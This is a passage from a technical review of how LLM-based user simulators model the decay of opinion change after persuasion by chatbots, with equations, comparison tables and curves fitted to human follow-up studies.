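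Here λ does determine how long an opinion lasts if nothing renews it, but the opinion fades towards uncertainty. If the two strengths decay at the same rate, the gap between them shrinks until it falls below the threshold. So a simulated person whom a friend has talked out of opposing a policy would end up undecided. In the British follow-ups, average opinions instead moved back towards those of the control group.

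### Where the decay constants come from

| System | Constants | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 0.995 an hour | The designers' choice, with no source given |
| RecAgent | β and δ | Shape of the curve from memory research, values left to the designer |
| H-MEM | Fading rate and feedback weights | Ebbinghaus's curve, with feedback weights from a language model |
| GATSim | 0.90 or 0.95 a day, lifespans from 2 hours to 8 days | Shape of the curve from memory research, values recommended or tuned by the designers |
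| RecLoop | Window and reflection interval of five cycles | Practical reasons, including computing cost |
| CoDiNG | λ, μ and γ | Search for the values that best predicted students' opinions |

Park and colleagues did not need a decay rate that was accurate over a month, since their town ran for two days of game time. In that time, the recency term of an unretrieved memory falls only to 0.79. They judged the design by whether the townspeople behaved believably, and they list failing to retrieve a relevant memory among the most common errors. A designer who wants a simulated user to forget like a person would want some of those errors.

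The forgetting curves used in RecAgent, H-MEM and GATSim have better support, but psychologists measured them on memory for learned material. Applying them to opinions assumes that a belief fades along with the memory of its reasons, but the experiments with fictional candidates found that people's preferences can outlast their memory of the details.

Other designers make a program forget in order to save money or protect privacy. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six policies for handling a memory store that exceeds its budget, such as dropping the oldest entry, the least recently used one or a random one. It scored them on how coherent the simulated characters were, whether they reached their goals, what they recalled about one another, how well they kept secrets and what they cost to run. A hybrid policy had the highest combined score, about 0.911. This result is useful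 for designing an assistant, but a policy can score well on all five measures and still let a character keep an opinion far longer than a person would.

CoDiNG is the only one of the six systems in the table with a decay rate fitted to people's opinions. Nurek and colleagues used records of who contacted whom among students at the University of Notre Dame from 2011 to 2013, along with surveys of the same students' views each semester. For each of six topics, including euthanasia and the legalization of marijuana, they tried 200 combinations of settings. They started the model from the first survey, chose the combination that best predicted the next three, and tested it on the last two.

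The search selected settings with almost no forgetting. For five topics, it selected a power law with λ = 10⁻⁶, the slowest rate available. At that rate, an opinion keeps 99.998% of its strength after a billion units of time, whatever the unit. For the sixth topic, whether the government should guarantee everyone a job, it selected the slowest exponential. On the two topics that Nurek and colleagues discuss in detail, turning forgetting off barely changed the results.

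Between the surveys used for testing, 22% to 42% of the students changed their answer, depending on the topic. Since most did not, a model that predicts very little change scores well. On five of the six topics, a rule that assumed no opinion would change predicted individual answers better than CoDiNG did.

The fitted rate also depended heavily on how Nurek and colleagues scored the predictions. When they gave three times as much weight to students who had changed their minds, the decay function selected for opinions on the job guarantee changed from the slowest exponential to the fastest power law in the search (λ = 0.5). At that rate, an opinion loses nine-tenths of its strength in 100 units of time. If the same data can support both rates, they don't determine how fast opinions fade.

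Even a stable estimate would not have measured retention, because the surveys didn't isolate an induced shift. They recorded whatever the students thought at the time, including views they had held for years and views that their friends kept reinforcing.

### Forgetting the argument, or only ceasing to agree

A memory store can simulate a user who keeps her view but forgets the reasons for it, if the program writes a reflection while the argument is still available. In GATSim, a conversation of the highest importance expires after two days if nothing revives it, while an equally important reflection written the same evening lasts eight days. For about six days, the simulated user would support the policy without being able to retrieve the chatbot's argument for it. If asked for her reasons, she might still give some, since a language model can easily make up plausible ones.

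If no reflection is written before the memory of the argument fades, the view is lost too. In Generative Agents, the timing of reflections depends partly on unrelated events, because a reflection is triggered when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. At an average importance of 3, that takes just over 50 events, and a user who has only a few short sessions might not reach that number for weeks. Two users who heard the same argument could therefore stay persuaded for different lengths of time because one had a more eventful week.

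A user who remembers the argument but has drifted back to her old opinion is much harder to simulate. When the experimenter mentions the policy, the program retrieves the chatbot's arguments and her rating of 52, but neither indicates that she has stopped agreeing. Lowering the recency of these memories doesn't help, because it makes her less likely to remember the argument.

H-MEM's feedback rule comes closer. Sun and Zeng give the example of someone who loved skiing but came to hate it after some event. If the assistant suggests a ski trip and she objects, the program reduces the weight of the old memory. This works when there is an event to record and an occasion to object, but there is neither when a person's enthusiasm for a policy simply wears off. The designer could have the program write "she is no longer so sure about the policy" into the store after three weeks, but then something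 outside the store has to determine when she changes her mind and by how much.

### Asking the example user again

The table gives the user's answer after a month, with any further sessions again on other subjects.

| Memory design | After a month without sessions | After a month with 60 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 52 | 52, if the new rating or a reflection still ranks high enough |
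| RecAgent, once the change is in long-term memory | 52 or 40, by chance | 52 or 40, by chance |
| GATSim | 40 | 40, unless she retrieves the memory often enough to renew it |

The first row assumes that the model follows the latest rating it can find. Her original rating of 40 is also a memory on the same topic, so the program will probably retrieve both ratings, and the model has to work out which is current.

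None of these designs has a built-in way to make a single user answer 45, which is roughly what the British results imply. A designer could reach that average by adjusting the lifespans until about 40% of users still retrieve the change, but the average would hold only for the question used in the adjustment. That question names the policy, which is the best possible cue for retrieving the old conversation. If a chatbot instead asked the user which party she planned to vote for, the memory might rank too low to be included in the prompt, and she would answer as though nobody had persuaded her.

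## Simulators with an explicit belief state

A simulator with a belief state stores the user's opinion itself. In the example, the program might record the user's opinion of the policy as 40, change it to 52 after the chatbot's arguments, and pass the current number to a language model that writes her reply.

Because the program stores the belief separately, a designer can lower it from 52 to 46 without deleting the conversation. The simulated user then remembers the argument but has partly stopped agreeing with it, a combination that is hard to simulate with a memory store. Current simulators make little use of this option because their update rules respond to messages and events but not to the passing of time.

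### Scripted and induced change

*AMemGym* and *From Recall to Forgetting* script the user's changes in advance. This suits tests of whether an assistant tracks those changes, because the experimenter knows the right answer for every date.

However, a script cannot be used to measure persuasion. Suppose it moves the user's belief from 40 to 46 over a month. She reaches 46 whether she talks to a persuasive chatbot or chats about cats and dogs. The induced shift D(0) is zero, so retention is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. An experimenter without a control run would see a 6-point rise and might attribute it to the chatbot.

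To find out whether a simulated user's belief change is scripted or depends on the assistant, an experimenter can run the same user with two very different assistants and compare the stored beliefs afterwards. If the beliefs are identical, the change is scripted. If they differ, the experimenter also needs to run the user twice with the same assistant, because a language model's random choices can produce differences too.

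A belief change is induced only if the assistant's messages are an input to the update rule. A simulator can have both induced and scripted changes. For example, scripted news might shift every user's belief by the same amount, while an update rule adds the chatbot's effect.

### Belief traces from people

Alongside their simulator, Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade human participants in the United States. GPT-5 was allowed to lie and was limited to about 300 characters per message. Most conversations had four turns.

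GPT-5 shifted people's views more than control conversations did, whether the people discussed a standard debating topic, talked by voice, or brought a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. The control group in this comparison had only nine people.

The traces, which record a rating after every message, are more informative than the averages. Eighty-four people discussed whether social media are making people stupid, and the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort their traces into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending 0.039 further in the persuader's direction on average. The 40 in the other moved a lot early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back, ending 0.437 further on average. If 1 stands for the whole rating scale, these shifts are about 4 and 44 points out of 100. The average over all 84 people is about 23 points, which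 is far from either group's average.

The researchers told the algorithm to find two groups, so this doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. They also say that the groups differ mainly in the size of the shift. People who started with a higher rating were also more likely to be in the second group. GPT-5 argued against the claim whenever someone started above 50, so some of the movement could be regression to the mean, as in the study of moral judgements in Hong Kong.

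### From a message to a new belief

The simulator represents beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of statements linked by arrows, where each arrow means that believing one statement makes belief in another more or less likely. Moore and colleagues built a network for each of 27 debating topics, using a language model to write four related beliefs per topic and draw the arrows. For the claim about social media, one belief was that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens people's attention span.

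A second language model then estimated how likely a random American adult would be to give each of the 32 possible combinations of true and false answers about four beliefs and the claim. The researchers fitted the network to these estimates and removed beliefs that had no path to the claim, which left an average of 3.45 beliefs per topic. The structure of the simulated user's beliefs therefore comes from language models, and nobody checked it against a survey of real people's beliefs.

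The simulated user's state is a probability for each combination. Her belief in the claim is the total probability of the combinations in which the claim is true. When the persuader sends a message, the program takes three steps.

A language model divides the message into at most five arguments. For each argument, the model estimates how far it supports the persuader's goal (p, from 0 to 1), identifies the beliefs it concerns, and estimates its relevance to each belief (r, from 0 to 1). The model also scores how much each argument relies on logic, emotion and the speaker's authority.

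**Updating the beliefs.** Ordinary code does this part. It first calculates the force of the argument on a particular belief,

f = (φ / 3) × r

where φ depends on the argument's rhetorical style and on how susceptible this user is to that style. It then converts p into a direction between −1 and 1,

u = 2(p − 0.5)

and combines the two into a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the argument changes the odds that the belief is true:

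LR = 1 + f × u, if u is positive
LR = 1 / (1 + f × |u|), if u is negative

An argument with u = 0 changes nothing. The code multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by LR, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

A language model writes the user's reply from the new beliefs, the conversation so far and the list of arguments. It is instructed not to state the beliefs' numerical values. The experimenter reads the belief from the network, so clumsy wording in the reply doesn't distort the measurement, but it may influence what the persuader writes next.

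The user in the example starts at 40, so her odds of agreeing are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. If the chatbot's argument directly concerns the policy, with φ = 1.2, r = 0.9 and p = 0.88, then f is 0.36, u is 0.76 and LR is about 1.27. Her odds rise to 0.849, which puts her at 46. A second argument of the same strength takes her to 52.

An argument about a supporting belief moves her less. Suppose she would favour the policy with probability 0.6 if she thought it would save money and 0.3 if she didn't, and she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it will. The same likelihood ratio of 1.27, applied to the belief about saving money, raises her support for the policy only from 40 to 41.7. The chatbot does best with arguments about beliefs strongly linked to the policy.

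Each simulated user responds to only one style of message: logic, emotion or authority. These types are a design choice. In data from 32 people, messages that appealed to the speaker's authority were associated with smaller belief shifts.

The rule also doesn't reproduce a reversal seen in the human traces, where the people who moved most drifted back within minutes. As long as the persuader argues consistently for one side, every argument pushes a simulated user's belief the same way, unless the language model judges that the argument has hurt the persuader's case.

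### How closely the simulator matches people

Moore and colleagues compared their simulator with two simpler ones that did not use the update equations. In the first, a plain language model played the user and reported its agreement after each message. The second worked the same way, but its prompt also listed the related beliefs from the network.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Beliefs listed in the prompt | Plain language model | People |
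|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0–100, higher is better) | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Error when replaying real conversations (lower is better) | 0.1429 | 0.1450 | 0.1454 | 0.1507 |
| Difference between arguing for and against (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.236 | 0.154 | not measured |
| Extra movement with a naive persuader (lower is better) | −0.069 | +0.098 | +0.076 | not measured |

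The human-likeness scores are weaker evidence than they appear because another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned them after reading the conversations and the belief ratings. It gave real people only 80 out of 100, so the simulator's 81.3 means that the judge could not distinguish it from people on this scale, not that its beliefs changed for the same reasons or by the right amount. The simulator also used a related model, GPT-5.4 mini, for its language work, and a judge may favour text from its own model family.

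The replay test compares the simulators directly with people. The researchers gave each simulated user a real participant's starting beliefs, reran the conversation, and compared the simulated user's final beliefs with those of other participants who had started with similar beliefs. The Bayesian network had the smallest error, but it was only 0.0025 lower than the plain language model's. People had the largest error because individuals vary so much that one person's answer is a poor prediction of another's. A simulator can do better by staying close to the average. The test covered a single claim, and the researchers call the result a pilot signal.

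The naive persuader repeated one sentence every turn, stating that the claim was true or that it was false. The table gives the average movement this caused minus the average movement GPT-5 caused. The plain language model moved further in response to the bare assertion than to GPT-5's arguments. In one example, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, its agreement hardly changed when GPT-5 argued against the claim (0.027 to 0.030), but rose to 0.92, in the wrong direction, when the naive persuader repeated that the claim was false.

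The Bayesian network's belief shifted less in response to the naive persuader, as its equations would suggest, because a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority and so should have little force. This is probably closer to how people react, but no participant talked to the naive persuader, so there is no human result for comparison. Repetition can make a statement more believable, so people's beliefs might also have shifted a little.

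The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked strongest. The researchers tested five current models and the naive persuader on all three simulators, with 405 conversations per pairing. The naive persuader ranked first of the six against the simulator with beliefs in its prompt, second against the plain simulator, and last against the Bayesian network. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked considerably less persuasive against the network than against the other two. A developer who used the plain simulator to train a chatbot could reward it for repeating itself.

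All of these tests ended with the conversation. Moore and colleagues leave the durability of belief change to future work, along with relationships in which trust builds over time. The simulator's good results on how a belief changes from one message to the next therefore do not show how it should change over the following month.

### Knowledge that can only grow

The simulator in *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses code to update its record, but the record contains the user's knowledge instead of opinions. The simulator tests how well an assistant adapts its explanations to what a user already understands. Each topic is a graph of 10 to 30 concepts, some of which are prerequisites for others. For each concept, the user is unaware of it, struggles with it, partly understands it, or is sure of it. A simulated novice starts out unaware of half the concepts.

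After each exchange, a language model labels how well the assistant explained each concept, and fixed rules use those labels to update the simulated user's understanding. A good explanation moves her up one level, while a passing mention only moves her from unaware to struggling. She can't advance far in a concept if she lacks its prerequisites, and she absorbs less if the assistant covers too much at once.

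Lee and colleagues checked the simulator against 705 conversations between people and assistants. When people's results clearly differed between two assistants or teaching styles, the simulator favoured the same one in 73% of cases for mathematics and 74% for expert questions, where chance is 50%. Simpler simulators could produce only one of the measures, a rating of the conversation's overall quality. On that measure, the simulator agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), and the best of the simpler simulators agreed in 16 (73%). As in Moore and colleagues' replay test, the explicit state brought only a small gain when simulators were compared with real people.

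Under one of the rules, knowledge never declines within a session. That is reasonable for a conversation of at most 15 turns, but it would be a poor rule for opinions. If a chatbot raised the user's opinion score from 40 to 52, no counterargument could lower it. If a designer carried the same record into later sessions without adding another rule, the user would never forget anything she had learned.

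### Slow beliefs, fast moods and simulated days

In *Mind2Dialogue*, a language model performs the update, and the user's state carries over from turn to turn within a conversation. The record has a slow part, with the user's values, background and attitude to the assistant, and a fast part, with her mood, current concerns and passing judgements. It also contains a count of turns, unresolved goals, a history of trust and a summary of the interaction. Before each message, the model draws a new state from

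P(s_t | p, s_{t−1}, H_{<t})

where s_{t−1} is the previous state, p the persona and H_{<t} the conversation so far. Because that conversation includes the assistant's last reply, the assistant can induce a change.

"Slow" and "fast" here refer to turns, since the formula doesn't include elapsed time. If a designer saved the record and loaded it for a second session a month later, a simulated user who had ended the first session angry would still be angry until the model wrote the next update, and her changed opinion of the policy would not have faded either. The designer could put the date in the prompt so that the model might reduce her anger, but models tested in 2025 made poor use of timestamps when deciding whether information was out of date.

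*Mind2Dialogue* generates training data, and its quality checks filter out conversations in which the user conflicts with fixed attributes of her persona. If a designer reused the simulator for a manipulation test and the opinion under study counted as one of these attributes, the checks could remove the users whom the chatbot had changed most.

*E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten people over 60 days, with six time slots a day. They include a doctoral student, a nurse's colleagues on a hospital ward and the staff of a small lender. Their background, personality, habits and long-term ambitions stay fixed, while their goals, plans, interests, relationships and known facts can change. A language model proposes each action and judges its outcome, and a Python program merges the results into everyone's records for the next slot.

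This lets events happen to the simulated user between two chatbot sessions. A persuaded user could hear about the policy from a colleague or receive a message that changes her mind, and the program can schedule consequences for later dates. But beliefs don't fade on their own. Gong and colleagues say that a person's interests may fade but give no rule or rate, so any fading depends on the language model.

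An induced shift would also be hard to find among other changes. A language-model judge checked the simulated lives for changes in behaviour, goals or interests that nothing in the person's history supported. In a simpler simulation, where a model wrote everyone's day directly, the judge found such changes in 61.5% of the cases that should have stayed the same, and the rate for E²Sim was similar. These figures come from one run of each method, and the judge may be too strict. If they are roughly right, an experimenter would need many pairs of persuaded and control runs to detect a shift of 12 points.

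Gong and colleagues describe another simulator, LifeSim, as closely related. It models a user's beliefs, desires and intentions along with her physical surroundings, generates life events, and uses the resulting lives to test personal assistants. Here too, events can fill the months between sessions. They can substitute for forgetting only if enough of them concern the policy, and the designer would still have to work out how much of the induced belief change each one should undo.

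The simplest belief state is a "belief box", a list of statements in the prompt such as "I am slightly against the policy (40 out of 100)". If the list stays fixed, it works like the starting description in a simulator with resets, and a user who moved to 52 during a conversation returns to 40 when that conversation is cleared. If the language model rewrites the list after each session, the user stays at 52. Moore and colleagues tested a similar simulator with beliefs in its prompt. It did no better than the plain language model on human-likeness and worse on resisting the naive persuader. Writing beliefs down seems to help little if the model can change them without restriction.

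| Simulator | What it records | Who performs the update | What acts between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Probabilities of linked beliefs | Code, after a language model has split and labelled the message | Nothing |
| Lee and colleagues | Level of understanding of each concept | Code, after a language model has labelled the explanation | Nothing |
| *Mind2Dialogue* | Written state with a slow and a fast part | Language model | Nothing |
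| Gong and colleagues | Goals, plans, interests and known facts | Language model, with code merging the results | Events, but no rate of fading |
| Belief box | Statements in the prompt | Language model, or nobody | Nothing |

### Why the belief does not fade

The update rules in most of these simulators have the same general form. If b is the stored belief and m the next message, then

new b = U(b, m)

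During a month of silence there is no m, so the program never applies U and b doesn't change. The persuaded user is still at 52 and the control user at 40, so the induced shift is still 12 and retention is 1, as it would be after ten years of silence. In a network like Moore and colleagues', sessions on other subjects don't change b either, because arguments about the boiler don't concern any belief connected with the policy.

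In a network that multiplies odds, opposing arguments hardly reduce the effect, although they seem to eventually wear such effects away in election campaigns. Each argument multiplies the odds by a factor, and later arguments multiply the result without removing that factor. Suppose both users later hear two arguments against the policy, each exactly as strong as the chatbot's two arguments for it, and the language model labels them identically in both runs. The persuaded user falls from 52 back to her original 40, and the control user falls from 40 to 29. The shift between them is still about 11 points, so retention is 0.91.

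A language model that rewrites a written belief state is less predictable because it may accidentally drop or soften an opinion. Such losses would resemble those in a running summary, and their rate would depend on the number of updates, not the number of days.

### A belief that returns towards an anchor

The smallest repair is to give the user a second number, an anchor towards which her belief returns when nobody is persuading her. The anchor starts at her original rating. After a conversation, it moves by a fraction f of the shift, and the rest of the shift then fades with a time constant τ (tau), measured in days. (This f has nothing to do with the force of an argument in Moore and colleagues' equations.)

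If the anchor is a, the belief changes between sessions at the rate

db/dt = −(b − a) / τ

so the further the belief is from the anchor, the faster it returns. After a gap of t days, the program can calculate the new value in one step:

b(t) = a + (b(0) − a) × e^(−t/τ)

For a user who started at b₀ and shifted by Δ, the anchor after the conversation is b₀ + fΔ, and the distance left to fade is (1 − f)Δ. Substituting these gives

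b(t) = b₀ + fΔ + (1 − f)Δ × e^(−t/τ)

The control user stays at b₀. Subtracting her rating and dividing by Δ leaves the retention:

R(t) = f + (1 − f) × e^(−t/τ)

Retention starts at 1 and falls towards f. After τ days, the part that fades has shrunk to 37% of its starting size.

With f = 0.25 and τ = 30 days (round numbers for illustration, not estimates from people), the user's anchor moves from 40 to 43. After 30 days, retention is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.368 = 0.53, and she answers 46.3. After ten months, almost all of the temporary part has gone, and she answers 43.

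| Belief state | After a week | After a month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change between sessions | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Return towards an anchor, f = 0.25 and τ = 30 days | 50.1 | 46.3 | 43.0 |

These answers are the same whether she spends the month in silence or has 60 sessions on other subjects. Splitting the month into gaps of 10 and 20 days also changes nothing, because e^(−10/τ) × e^(−20/τ) = e^(−30/τ). Asking her opinion doesn't renew the belief change either, unless the designer adds a rule for that. Code calculates the decay from the dates, so the language model doesn't have to track time.

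The other designs correspond to extreme settings. With f = 1, or with a τ of many years, the belief is permanent, as in the simulators above. With f = 0 and a τ close to zero, the user is back at 40 before the next session, as after a reset.

Putting both anchors in the same wrong place makes the absolute ratings wrong but doesn't affect retention. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that everyone drifts towards 60 and starts both anchors there. The persuaded and the control user will both drift upwards, but the difference between them will still shrink according to the same R(t), because whatever the two anchors have in common cancels out.

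In a Bayesian network, returning only the rating of the policy to its anchor would leave the supporting beliefs where the chatbot put them. The user would have gone back to opposing a policy while still accepting every reason for it. A designer can avoid this by storing an anchor for the whole set of combinations. If p is the current probability of a combination and q its anchor, then after a gap

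new p = w × p + (1 − w) × q, with w = e^(−t/τ)

The user's belief in any statement is a sum of such probabilities, so all her beliefs return towards their anchors at the same rate. To make her forget her reasons faster than her conclusion, the designer has to give them separate rates and decide how to keep the network consistent.

The effect of repeated persuasion now accumulates. If the chatbot adds another 12 points at the end of the first month, the user goes from 46.3 to 58.3 and her anchor from 43 to 46. A month later she answers 50.5. Without fading she would be at 64, and after a reset she would be at 40. Since the anchor moves by 3 points each time, about 20 such conversations would push it to the end of the scale. The equation sets no limit, and nobody has measured whether people's opinions accumulate shifts in this way, so a designer might make f smaller for later conversations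 on the same subject.

The designer also has to choose how f varies between users, and follow-up averages don't determine this. With f = 0.25 for everyone, each user ends at 43. If f is 1 for a quarter of users and 0 for the rest, the average is the same at every date, but one user in four stays at 52.

The equation can't reproduce some human results. Retention never rises above 1, which rules out a shift that grows after the conversation, and it falls smoothly, which rules out a correction that works until the user forgets it. A simulated user could have different values of f and τ for different kinds of belief, with a low f for corrections of familiar myths and a higher one for opinions on new subjects.

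The language model that writes the user's messages can still contradict the belief state if it also reads the conversation history. If the history contains "I'd say 52 now" and the belief state now contains 46.3, the model may repeat the old number or invent a reason why the user changed her mind. The experimenter can still read the current rating from the state, but a chatbot under test sees only the user's messages, so a user who keeps repeating her old opinion will still seem persuaded to it.

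## Can a simulator be fitted to human decay curves?

The anchor equation for a belief state has two free parameters: f, the share of a shift that stays, and τ, which sets how fast the rest fades. A designer with data on how quickly people lose an induced belief shift could fit both. Calibration means fitting a simulator's parameters this way, then checking its decay curve against human data not used in the fit. The designer first has to decide what the simulator should match, because it can reproduce how far a conversation moves a user without reproducing how much of that shift remains a month later.

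### Three targets

Most of the human data concern the size of the immediate shift, D(0). In the British conversations that researchers later followed up, AI systems moved people by an average of 12.9 points. Another result from the same project tests a simulator more strictly than this average does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that limiting the AI to skilled debaters' message length and writing speed cut its replies from 294 words to 55 and its effect by 4.2 points. A simulated user should also move less when the persuader's messages are shortened like this. If she moves just as far, the simulator may match the average without reproducing what causes the shift in people.

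A designer can also try to match how a belief changes over the course of a conversation. Moore and colleagues recorded these changes in people and compared them with their simulator's. *DEBATE* (2025) provides similar data for groups, in which people wrote short posts and talked in pairs over three rounds. Simulated groups converged more strongly than human ones, and conversation partners influenced their members more. Training the models on the human data made their messages more like people's in wording and length, but did not bring their opinions closer to people's.

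The remaining target is retention over weeks, R(t). Because retention is a ratio, a simulator can match it and still get the immediate shift wrong. A simulated user who moves 30 points and keeps 12 of them has the same retention as a person who moves 10 and keeps 4. Conversely, Moore and colleagues' simulator follows a conversation fairly well but does not model forgetting.

A literature search up to October 2026 found no simulator fitted to human retention over weeks. One may still exist, since a company could have built it privately or a paper could describe it in other terms. But its absence would be unsurprising, because there is little human data to fit a simulator to. Noels and colleagues note in their review that follow-ups are rare in experiments on persuasion by language models.

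### The closest case

The closest thing to such a simulator comes from economics. In *LLM Survey Framework*, Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) had GPT-4.1 play 200 American survey respondents, with personas drawn from a Federal Reserve survey. Each simulated respondent forecast inflation for the next 12 months, received a fact such as the latest inflation rate, and made a new forecast. For one starting date, in the second quarter of 2018, they then asked the same simulated respondents for a new forecast every month for a year.

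They measured the effect by how much less the new forecast depended on the respondent's original one. On their scale, −1 means the respondent dropped the old forecast entirely in favour of the new information, and 0 means the information made no difference. After three months, the effect was about half its initial size. By six months it was no longer statistically significant, and after about a year it had vanished.

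Wu and colleagues found the simulated decay consistent with human follow-ups after three and six months. They did not fit the decay to those results, and their simulator has no forgetting rate that they could have adjusted. The comparison covers only one subject, one starting date and one kind of information.

The result is still surprising for a simulator that carries its history. The respondents kept a memory of earlier questions, and the follow-up prompt added little more than the current month. A simulated user with her earlier rating of a policy in her history would probably repeat it.

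Inflation forecasts differ from policy opinions, however, because an inflation figure goes out of date. A respondent in November has good reason to give little weight to a figure from May, even if she remembers it perfectly. The new date may also have made the model draw on later news. In a separate check, none of the simulated respondents had heard of the September 11 attacks when the prompt set the date to August 2001, and all of them had when it said October, so moving the date forward apparently changes what the model treats as known. The effect could therefore have shrunk because of newer information rather than forgetting, and a designer can't assume that a new date would weaken a policy opinion in the same way.

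### What a designer can adjust

If a simulator resets after each episode, its designer can fit the users' starting beliefs and their reactions within an episode, but not their retention across episodes, because the reset fixes it at zero.

A designer who uses carried history can change the length of the window or the way the model writes its summaries. If the model rewrites the summary daily, with a 97% chance of keeping the new belief each time, the simulator matches the political data after one month but not after ten. To match both figures, the chance would have to rise to about 99.6% after the first month. Rewording the summarizer's instructions is unlikely to produce such exact probabilities. If the designer uses code to enforce them, she has in effect built a belief state.

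A sliding window can match the group averages only if users differ in how much they talk. If the window holds 32 sessions, 60% of users would need to have more than 32 sessions in the first month, and 14% would need to have fewer than 32 in ten months. Talkative users would then lose the belief while quiet ones kept it, and none of the human follow-ups gives a reason to expect this.

In a memory store, the constants act on the memories, so any effect on the belief is indirect. *FadeMem* (2026) gives each memory a strength that falls with time t according to

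e^(−λt^β)

where λ is smaller for important memories. The exponent β is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones. These values are meant to imitate human memory, but they don't suit the political data even if a designer treats the strength as the share of the belief that remains. With β = 0.8 and λ chosen to leave 0.40 after one month, only 0.003 is left after ten. Passing through both human figures would take a β of about 0.33.

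A belief state lets the designer fit the decay directly. A decay term is easy to program, and some simulators already have one for emotions. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of 25 people over 12 hours, emotions return towards neutral with a half-life of 120 minutes. A designer could easily apply the same term to a belief and lengthen the half-life to a few weeks, but finding the right number of weeks is harder.

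### Fitting a curve to two measurements

The follow-ups on British political opinions provide two data points. About 40% of the effect remained after one month (the measured values were 36% and 42%), and 14% remained after about ten months. The fit below is only an illustration, because it combines two studies with different AI systems, conversations and participants, and assumes their results lie on one curve.

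The simplest candidate is a single exponential. If 0.40 remains after one month, then after ten months

R(10) = 0.40^10 ≈ 0.0001

That would reduce a 12.9-point effect to about a thousandth of a point, but the researchers measured 1.9 points. Fitting the exponential to the ten-month value instead makes it decay too slowly, leaving 0.82 of the effect after one month. Even fitting it to the lower end of the ten-month confidence interval, 0.4 points, would leave 0.71 after one month.

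If the two studies share a curve, it must fall quickly at first and slowly later. The evidence for the slow part is weak, because the 1.9 points are only about two and a half standard errors above zero.

The anchor equation, R(t) = f + (1 − f) × e^(−t/τ), has the right shape. After ten months the temporary part has practically gone, so f is 0.14. With t in months, the one-month value then gives

e^(−1/τ) = (0.40 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.302

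and τ = 0.84 months, or about 25 days. With 0.36 or 0.42 as the one-month value, τ would be 22 or 27 days.

A power law fits equally well:

R(t) = (1 + t/0.18)^(−0.487)

Under this curve, no part of the belief change is permanent. Both curves pass through both points, as any reasonable curve with two adjustable parameters can, so the fit is not evidence for either. The table shows where the curves differ for the user who moved from 40 to 52.

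| Time since persuasion | Retention with an anchor | Her answer | Retention under the power law | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.79 | 49.5 | 0.67 | 48.0 |
| 1 month | 0.40 | 44.8 | 0.40 | 44.8 |
| 3 months | 0.16 | 42.0 | 0.25 | 43.0 |
| 10 months | 0.14 | 41.7 | 0.14 | 41.7 |
| 2 years | 0.14 | 41.7 | 0.09 | 41.1 |

At three months, the curves differ by about 1.1 points on a 12.9-point effect. The ten-month survey, with 2,782 people, had a standard error of about 0.74 points, so another survey of that size could easily fail to detect the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 10,000 people, assuming precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

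A follow-up after one week would be more informative, because the gap then is about 1.6 points and around 4,700 people would be enough to detect it. Researchers who want to know how belief change fades over a year might learn a lot from one cheap extra measurement in the first week.

The uncertainty in the ten-month figure affects the whole fit. Its interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points corresponds to a retention between 0.031 and 0.256. The next table shows the calculation for both ends of that range, with the one-month value kept at 0.40.

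| Retention at 10 months | f | τ | 3 months, with an anchor | 3 months, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.03 | 32 days | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.140 | 0.14 | 25 days | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.256 | 0.26 | 19 days | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Retention after three months could thus be from 0.08 to 0.32, which puts the user's answer between 41 and 44. This range does not account for errors in the immediate effects or in the one-month value.

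People returned after 5 to 10 months, but this spread hardly matters for the curve with an anchor, which is already flat at 0.14 after five months. The power law gives 0.19 at five months, and a researcher would need each participant's own delay, instead of the median, to fit it properly.

### Where simulated users start and how they react

Before a decay term can apply, the simulated user must hold an initial belief and then shift from it. Current models have trouble with both steps.

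*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test. 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each subject, and then gave their opinions again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated every participant individually and read the same comments.

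All six models failed to infer a participant's first opinion from details such as her age, education and personality. Most gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. Their final answers, which they produced by updating these invented opinions, were also wrong. Giving the models the participant's real first answer helped a lot, and five of the six then showed no overall lean in either direction.

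That is encouraging for calibration, but large errors can cancel out and leave no overall lean. On a five-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the average error for one person ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 steps, depending on the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is 16 to 23 points, more than the example user's whole shift. The models also changed their answers more often than the participants did, but by smaller amounts, and many participants didn't change theirs at all.

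Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in simulations with many sessions. Each session starts from the belief the simulated user held at the end of the previous one, so a simulation that began with real opinions gradually comes to depend on invented ones. Pohl and colleagues tested only a single update, so nobody yet knows how fast this happens. A fitted decay term could hide the drift by pulling a badly simulated belief back towards the anchor between sessions.

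In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found similar problems. They gave 12 open models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people who had judged statements about immigration or energy, seen other people's answers and had a chance to revise their own. The correlation between a model's first answers and those of its human counterparts was never higher than 0.31. The models changed their answers more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 followed others' opinions more closely. Stronger models may do better, since most of these were small or medium-sized, but Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models did not always simulate people more accurately.

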